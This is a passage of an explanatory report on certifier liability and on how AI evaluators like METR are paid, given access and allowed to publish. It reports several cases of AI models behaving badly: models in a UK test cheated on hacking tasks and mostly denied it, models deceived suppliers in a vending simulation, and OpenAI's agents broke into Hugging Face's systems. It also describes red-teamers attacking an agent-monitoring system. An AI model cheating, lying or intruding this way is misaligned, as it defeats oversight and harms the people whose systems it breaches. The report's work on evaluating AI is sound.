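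In an example of the second case, bonds have default probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 10%, and an honest rater calls a bond "safe" if its probability is below 5%. A new law then makes the rater pay damages of 100 on half of all defaults among "safe" bonds, however careful it was. A "safe" grade earns the rater 1 more than a "risky" one. For a bond with a 3% chance of default, expected damages of 1.5 exceed that gain, so the rater calls it risky. The rater now calls only bonds below 2% safe, so investors can no longer tell bonds between 2% and 5% from those above 5%.

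| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Average default probability of "safe" bonds | 2.5% | 1% |
| Average default probability of "risky" bonds | 7.5% | 6% |
| Share of the variation in risk that grades reflect | 75% | 48% |

A "safe" grade becomes rarer but stronger evidence of safety, while a "risky" grade becomes weaker evidence of risk. Overall, investors learn less from the grades than before, even if they understand the change.

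Concern for reputation can also make advisers cautious, even without the threat of a lawsuit. Dimitrov and colleagues cite a model by Morris (2001) in which an adviser afraid of seeming prejudiced recommends the politically safe policy whatever the evidence, so the advice conveys no information. Liability is more likely to improve honesty, rather than produce caution, if courts impose it for lies and carelessness instead of for every failure.

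### How US rating agencies avoided liability

US courts have often treated ratings as opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech, as in Jefferson County's case against Moody's. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, this defence required plaintiffs to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, which stopped most lawsuits before trial. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that agencies had this journalistic protection even for ratings that issuers had paid for. Auditors face liability, but they confirm past events, which leave less room for disagreement than forecasts of default.

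Rule 436(g) also protected the agencies from expert liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act. A company that offers securities to the public must file a registration statement, and Section 11 makes experts liable for material misstatements in the parts they certify. Investors need not prove intent, but an expert can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. Chapman's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that, under the rule, ratings by officially recognised agencies did not count as an expert's work. Issuers could therefore include a rating without the agency's consent.

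The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of July 2010, abolished the rule. The major agencies responded by refusing to consent to the use of their ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for public offerings of asset-backed securities, so the refusal blocked new deals. Hamilton (2010) reports that the securities industry's trade association called the change a roadblock.

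In a letter to the car lender Ford Motor Credit on 22 July 2010, the SEC let issuers of these securities leave out the ratings for six months. It extended the relief indefinitely that November, according to Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit "No Action" Letter*. Corporate bond issuers did not have to include ratings, so the agencies could avoid Section 11 liability for those bonds by withholding consent.

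Sangiorgi and Spatt call the attempt to impose liability "spectacularly unsuccessful". Ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw the relief it gave Ford Motor Credit in 2010 and hold rating agencies responsible for false ratings (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*, 2022). Another petition followed in January 2023, according to the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*.

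The agencies could resist because the rules required something that only they could supply. Before making such a certifier liable, a regulator must ensure that the market can operate without its certificate. Otherwise, the certifier can defeat the law by refusing to work under it.

### Corporate ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Other parts of the Act survived. They allowed investors to base a fraud case against an agency on its knowing or reckless failure to investigate a security reasonably. They also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies and allowed it to suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

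Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether this greater exposure improved ratings. They examined 26,625 rating announcements for US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding financial companies, and controlled for measures of each company's risk, such as debt and share-price volatility. They also looked separately at industries where Fitch had the smallest market share, assuming, as Becker and Milbourn had, that Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect there.

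| Change after the Act | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | About 8 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |

A false warning here means a junk rating on a bond that does not default within a year. Share prices also fell less after downgrades, by 1.25% instead of 2.46%, although the evidence for this change is statistically weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves, and that investors therefore paid less attention to downgrades.

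The results depend heavily on the controls. Before adjustment, the average rating rose from BB+ to BBB− after the Act and false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% of announcements, because companies' finances were recovering from the recession. Dimitrov and colleagues found that adding controls for the economy made little difference, and that the effects grew stronger as the Act came closer to becoming law. Ratings also became more cautious after the 2001 recession, but the change did not follow the same pattern across industries, and share prices did not react less to downgrades.

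The measure of false warnings is less persuasive than the size of its effect suggests. Most junk bonds survive any given year, so even a correct junk rating usually counts as a false warning. Using a two-year period gave the same result but leaves much of this problem in place. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the study could detect the harm from extra caution but not its main possible benefit, fewer defaults among highly rated bonds. It also excluded structured products, where rating inflation had done the most damage.

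Weaker reactions to downgrades may have other causes. The Act ended the agencies' exemption from Reg FD, which had let companies give them private information. If companies then told the agencies less, downgrades would contain less news. But *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the agencies argued the change would make little difference. The change also does not readily explain why the effect was concentrated where Fitch was weak.

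The Act also told regulators to stop relying on ratings, so a downgrade may have mattered less to investors even if it was just as accurate. *The Game Changer* (2021) supports this explanation. After the Act, companies near the boundary between junk and investment grade were less likely to seek a third rating, and a third rating affected borrowing costs much less. But regulators made many of the required changes late in or after the period that Dimitrov and colleagues studied, so these changes probably explain only part of the result.

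Greater caution among rating agencies could also affect the companies they rate. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies reduced borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated ones. This reduction is not necessarily a loss. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Acquisition Activity* (2025) found that companies became more selective about takeovers and that investors responded more favourably to the deals they made.

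### What certifiers have had to pay

S&P's largest penalty came long after the conduct it punished. The ratings at issue were issued from 2004 to 2007. US Attorney General Holder said that the investigation began in November 2009 and led to a lawsuit in 2013. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, with half going to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement*). At an annual discount factor δ of 0.9, a payment of $1.375 billion nine years later has the same deterrent effect as an immediate payment of about $530 million.

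S&P did not admit breaking the law, but it accepted a statement of facts. According to that statement, relevant staff knew in 2007 that many loans in the mortgage securities S&P was rating were overdue and that losses were probable, yet S&P continued to issue and confirm favourable ratings. This is better evidence of dishonesty than the losses are, but it does not show that staff disbelieved the ratings they had issued in earlier years.

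When S&P settled, it was the only rating agency the department had sued, although its rivals had given similar securities top ratings, the NZ Herald noted. In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to settle similar claims by the federal government and a group of states.

In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), the Federal Court of Australia held S&P liable for negligence to local councils that had bought a complex AAA-rated product and lost most of their money. The judge ruled that S&P owed the councils a duty of care and found that no reasonably competent agency would have given the product that rating. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

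The European litigation over PIP breast implants shows how slow and unpredictable liability can be. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of PIP, the French manufacturer, in 1997 and renewed its approval several times. From late 2002 PIP filled many implants with an unapproved silicone gel, which its staff hid before audits. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month.

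French courts first ordered TÜV to pay, then cleared it in July 2015, after it had paid victims €5.8 million (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015)). France's highest court overturned the 2015 decision in 2018, and appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV at fault in 2021. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim for €40,000 (DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017)).

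In May 2023 the Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV was at fault. PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, and TÜV's auditors had access to the purchase records. EU law required certifiers to act once evidence suggested that a product might not comply, although it did not generally require them to check such records or make surprise visits. The court sent the question of damages to Lyon because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began.

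A companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also held TÜV's French subsidiary at fault. Its auditors had played down departures from the approved system and grown closer to PIP. The ruling allowed compensation for anxiety and for victims outside the EU. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites further rulings from January and June 2024, which also considered whether the certifier could have detected the defect in the circumstances.

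Individual awards have been modest. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). But with many thousands of claimants, the total could be large.

### A careful certifier with the wrong method

Suppose a certifier carefully applies the accepted method and believes its results, but the method is wrong. Hundreds of certified products fail together. Users lose 1,000, but the certifier has assets of 200.

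Under strict liability, the certifier owes the full loss of 1,000 however careful it was. This gives it a reason to look for flaws in its method, and the court does not have to judge its care. But the certifier can pay only 200, so users bear most of the loss, and liability beyond 200 has no further effect on its behavior. An honest certifier may respond by giving lower grades or by refusing to take part, as the rating agencies did in 2010.

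Under a negligence rule, the certifier owes nothing if the court agrees that it took reasonable care. Users then bear the loss, but honest certifiers have less reason to be overcautious. However, every certifier may use the same accepted method to avoid liability, and nobody will test whether it works. Judges may also mistake an honest error for carelessness once they know the outcome.

Courts could reduce the first danger by treating a certifier as negligent if it ignores evidence that contradicts its results, as the French rulings suggest. Under that test, using a rating model could be an honest mistake in 2005 but negligent in 2007, once staff knew that losses were probable. This test suits the hard case best, because a certifier that used a wrong method would not be negligent unless it refused to correct it.

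Capping damages at, say, 50 would let the certifier survive and make it more willing to accept liability, but it would also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, reputation deters gains up to 45. Given the 20% chance of payment and the five-year delay, deterring a gain of 60 would take damages of at least 127, which is more than the cap allows. Exempting deliberate fraud from the cap would solve this only where victims could prove fraud.

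Insurance could compensate users for losses that exceed the certifier's own assets, but a fully insured certifier has less reason to be careful. An insurer can respond by inspecting the certifier's methods, charging more for risky ones and requiring the certifier to pay part of each claim. These measures work best for isolated mistakes. If a whole industry uses the same wrong method, the insurer may also miss the flaw and then face all the claims at once.

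## How AI evaluators are paid, given access and allowed to publish

Rating agencies, auditors and product certifiers such as TÜV get most of their income from fees paid by the clients they examine. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, takes no payment from AI companies. But only those companies can give it access to their internal data, their unreleased models and the staff who build the models. The most important terms in this market are therefore those on access and publication.

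### Who evaluates whom

METR names five companies that have worked with it on trial risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. There are also few evaluators. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* lists METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as the most notable. The post opposes AI evaluation in general, arguing that evaluations meant to reduce the risk of extinction have ended up helping the companies. More specialised evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Transluce, which has studied how models behave in conversations about mental health.

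METR depends on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. The five companies have also given METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure model use. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Taxpayers fund the UK institute, and AI companies pay some other evaluators for their work.

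Free tokens are worth money, but access to a company's internal data is the more important favour, as access was for stock analysts. METR could use its donors' money to buy tokens for a public model, but not to see internal data.

A government deadline is about to increase demand for evaluators. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

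### Terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic said it cannot publish some material relevant to its safety work because the material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions.

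EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, but it also decides what information belongs in those categories, which weakens the restraint they place on it.

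Anthropic has compared METR's arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. METR has similar access but not the same authority, because bank examiners work for a public agency and have a legal right to enter, while METR is there by invitation.

OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October 2026, seven months after a similar exercise at Anthropic. In November OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be an embedded assessor (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

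In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares its five conditions with Anthropic's terms.

| Condition in the Forum's letter | Anthropic's arrangements |
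|---|---|
| AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, give it other significant business or make rewards depend on its findings | METR takes no payment but receives free tokens |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with early talks with others |
| Evaluators publish findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect certain critical interests | METR publishes, and Anthropic decides what falls within the categories it may redact |
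| Protection from retaliation, with funding that survives an unflattering report | Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |

The letter rules out other significant business with the company but not a fee for the evaluation itself. A consulting firm such as Accenture would fail this condition if it also did substantial work with Anthropic's models for its other clients.

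The Forum's condition on redaction is less strict than it first appears, because a company could classify most of its research secrets as intellectual property. That is one of the interests the condition allows companies to protect, along with others including customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit may therefore be the more valuable part, since it would eventually let outsiders check the evidence.

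Access does not guarantee a good evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also noted that the software around a model can change what it can do, so a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model could miss this.

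Deeper access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later, in a second incident, had probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Redaction has affected some of METR's reviews of Anthropic much more than others. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that the company's models might automate research and development (R&D). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the company's case relied heavily on private evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on such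 evidence, and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

METR (2026) published two versions of that review, one covering the report as METR first received it and the other allowing for changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR advised readers to use the first. Publishing both is a useful safeguard, because a client could otherwise correct its report before the review was published and make the criticism look mistaken.

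METR ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

Redaction mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. In the terms of the earlier section on ownership, this is a report with a marked gap. Anthropic's right to redact was wider here than the fixed categories it described in October, perhaps because METR had begun this work in August.

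METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR quotes the company's stated reason, that the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

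Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an account of how it speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But the same reason could apply to almost any detailed evidence about the pace of research.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and wrote that Anthropic was still assessing the trade-off, but did not offer to show the committee the evidence in confidence, which would have carried less risk of helping competitors than publication.

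People have relied on the assessment even though they cannot see its best evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

### What METR concluded, and where it disagreed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the November assessment. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

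METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
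| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

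According to White's letter, Anthropic broadly agrees with these conclusions. METR was more critical of how the company had described the same trend in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

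METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was an example of coarse disclosure, because it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold. Readers of the public version alone could not have discovered this, which is a good reason to give evaluators access even when they cannot publish everything they see.

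METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the May review, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

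In both reviews, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's argument but agreed with its main conclusion. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low, but an evaluator anxious to keep its access might also limit itself to criticism the company could tolerate. Two reviews are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially when outsiders cannot examine the evidence.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

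When a company redacts the evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed METR's November findings to "an independent monitoring group". The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define independence in its AEF-1 standard, which includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

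*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman responded in a second essay, published on 3 December, that the standard has serious gaps.

AEF-1 includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The question does not cover people who have just left the company, have finished consulting for it or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

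One evaluator on METR's November assessment, for example, was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR did not hide the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for them. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers job talks even though the employment question does not.

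Bak-Coleman's other examples are harder to defend on this ground. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. A former OpenAI consultant, whom the company had credited as a contributor to its safety document on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model.

A ban on all such people would exclude many of those who understand advanced models, because the companies employ them. Disclosing their recent jobs would take almost no effort. An evaluator could also let someone with a conflict give advice but not decide the findings. Similarly, when American heart associations write medical guidelines, they let panel members with a conflict join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

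Another objection is that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival company from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

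The Forum's letter goes further than AEF-1 by saying that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators. But a minority stake might not count as owning or governing. An investment from a rival of the company being evaluated would also give the evaluator a reason to be too harsh, whereas the usual danger is that it will be too lenient.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. In a fictional example, an evaluator fears that a critical report will mean no more invitations, so writes a favourable one. The Forum's letter comes closest to addressing this in its condition on retaliation, but that condition covers lawsuits and loss of funding, not a company's decision not to invite an evaluator back. METR, for example, could keep all its donors' money and still lose the access it needs for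 its work.

Bak-Coleman's broadest concern is that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support many of the evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on AI risk. AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors' charities had a similar relationship with an environmental inspector.

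METR tests for conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. It wrote this test for staff working on an assessment, but Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of donors, companies and evaluators. The wider use is reasonable, but the direction of any bias is less clear. A donor with shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring findings, while one who donates because AI seems dangerous may be more receptive to alarming ones.

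Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Either step, if complete, would reduce the financial conflict. Bak-Coleman answers that the objection concerns the structure and whether the public can trust it, not any individual's motives. The Forum claims less for AEF-1 in its letter than Bak-Coleman implies. It calls AEF-1 one example of suitable terms and adds that "far more work will be necessary".

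## What the theory predicts for AI evaluators

Economists built their models of certification for markets where clients or users pay the certifier. Donors fund METR, and the companies it examines give it access, so each model applies to METR only where the model's premises hold.

### A handful of companies that return

Frenkel's account of double reputation requires repeat clients who can reward leniency. Any of the five companies that METR has worked with could return with its next model. To apply the n-client illustration to METR, "profit" has to mean everything the evaluator values, including access. If the five companies matter equally, and a company would shut METR out after an honest but damaging report, honesty is in METR's interest only if users have at least a 20% chance of discovering a false report.

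The companies probably don't matter equally to evaluators as clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. When clients differ in size, the chance of detection needed to keep the evaluator honest with a given client equals that client's share of everything the evaluator would lose in a scandal.

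| Assumption | Chance of detection that honesty requires |
|---|---|
| Five equal companies | 20% |
| Two companies supply 35% each, three supply 10% each | 35% for either large company |
| Donors supply half of what the evaluator would lose | 10% |
| Donors supply half of what the evaluator values, but would stay after a scandal | 20% |
| Donors supply half, and give a tenth less if a company leaves | 15% |
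| A government contract adds a sixth client of equal size | 17% |

Donations therefore make an evaluator more honest only if a scandal would put those donations at risk, and they help less if donors are partly paying for the evaluator's access.

Government testing can also raise the actual chance of detection. Suppose users would discover a false report 10% of the time, and a separate government test would expose it 15% of the time. The combined chance is 23.5%, enough to keep an evaluator with five equal clients honest. This works only if the government publishes what it finds. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting of such tests as uncommon and limited, though the UK institute is a partial exception.

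The weakest premise is that a company would shut an evaluator out. METR criticised Anthropic's arguments in May 2026 and still received deeper access in October. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so this does not show how a company would respond to a finding that it should not release a model.

### What access is worth to an evaluator

In Lim's model, analysts bias their forecasts to keep access to managers. The model applies to AI evaluators if companies can withdraw access at will and access improves the evaluator's work.

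AI companies can withdraw an evaluator's access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part voluntarily, which may pressure evaluators to avoid findings that endanger future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can cancel them. By that measure, METR controls its budget but only partly controls its free tokens.

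How much an evaluator gains from more access depends on what it is testing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could use. When the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped them more than seeing the model's internals. Seeing the internals was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's answer to a different question as the answer to the auditor's. For spotting lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access brought most of the benefit. Evaluators who study deception should therefore be more tempted to please companies than those who measure fairness are.

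Access can also be too narrow for an honest evaluator to do a good job. Goyal and colleagues describe how, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

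### Errors that surface late

Reputation works badly when users cannot tell whether a certifier was wrong. Suppose an honest evaluator passes one model a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, while a lenient evaluator passes one a year, each with a 10% chance. Users who start out 50% confident that an evaluator is honest would be only 62% confident after five years without an incident. One incident would cut their confidence from 50% to 9%, but a lenient evaluator might be trusted for years before one occurred.

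This premise holds for forecasts of rare disasters but much less for claims about released models, which other people can test within days. Reputation should therefore do more to keep an evaluator honest about how easily a released model gives dangerous advice than about whether a future model might escape human control.

The models under test add to the ambiguity because, if one misled an evaluator, users could easily mistake the evaluator's honest error for leniency, or the reverse. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on hacking tasks and that most denied it when asked. The AI Security Institute found the cheating with an automated monitor and treats its counts as lower bounds.

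Late evidence can also make evaluators too harsh, as in Mariano's model of rating agencies. If a warning leads a company to hold back an AI model, users may never find out whether the warning was justified.

### A surge in demand for evaluators

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model predicts careless ratings when business surges and other employers bid for skilled analysts. Skilled staff are scarce in AI evaluation, and AI companies can hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

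The model also assumes that the boom will end, which is doubtful for AI evaluation. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits (CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). In the model, a lasting rise in income can make a certifier more careful, because it has more to lose. The more likely danger is rushed work by inexperienced staff, especially before deadlines such as the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors.

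### Users who cannot check, and new evaluators

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, raters inflate ratings when enough investors take them at face value. Most people who rely on an AI evaluation cannot repeat it, and redactions can prevent even experts from checking it. But inflation in the model also depends on investors ignoring the rater's incentives, and some journalists and rival researchers clearly do consider the incentives of AI evaluators.

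Certificates can attract untrustworthy clients when users trust the certificates too readily. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites Edelman's study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

Companies can also exploit users who do not know how many tests took place. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on the ranking site Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and a company published only the best score, that score would on average be too high by about two standard deviations of measurement error. This resembles rating shopping, except that the company varies the product instead of the certifier.

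Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that charges companies per submission. The gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly in both runs in which language models played the companies. Two runs are very little evidence, and the simulation leaves out competing evaluators and the effect of an evaluator's reputation, both of which might have limited the problem.

Whether new evaluators improve certification depends on what their certificates are for. An evaluator that enters with a better public ranking resembles S&P when it entered insurance ratings, because it has to tell users something new. One that sells developers the audits Illinois requires could become as lenient as the New York garages, unless regulators or customers read the results critically.

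### Reasons the models may mislead

The models assume that certifiers want profit, but many AI evaluators are non-profits that want to reduce the risks of AI. Such an evaluator may refuse to mislead users even when lying would be profitable. But it may also soften one report to stay inside a company if it believes its presence there makes the world safer. The n-client condition still applies if the evaluator values future access for the good it can do.

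Staff and donors may also reward candour. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If a damaging report attracted new donations worth 5% of what an evaluator would lose in a scandal, the required chance of detection with five equal clients would fall from 20% to 15%. But donors can reward only candour they can see, and they may mistake alarming reports for accurate ones, which would encourage evaluators to exaggerate the risks.

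Some evaluators publish unwelcome findings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models from three companies all deceived suppliers while running a simulated vending-machine business. METR's terms have also improved since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which was confidential and gave it no right or duty to disclose what it found (*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*). This is good evidence that evaluators don't simply do what companies want. However, a test like Andon Labs' requires only the ability to run a model. The theory predicts that evaluators will be most lenient about findings that depend on confidential evidence and could delay a release, and there are few public cases of that kind.

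The most serious objection is that AI evaluators are not yet certifying anything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views.

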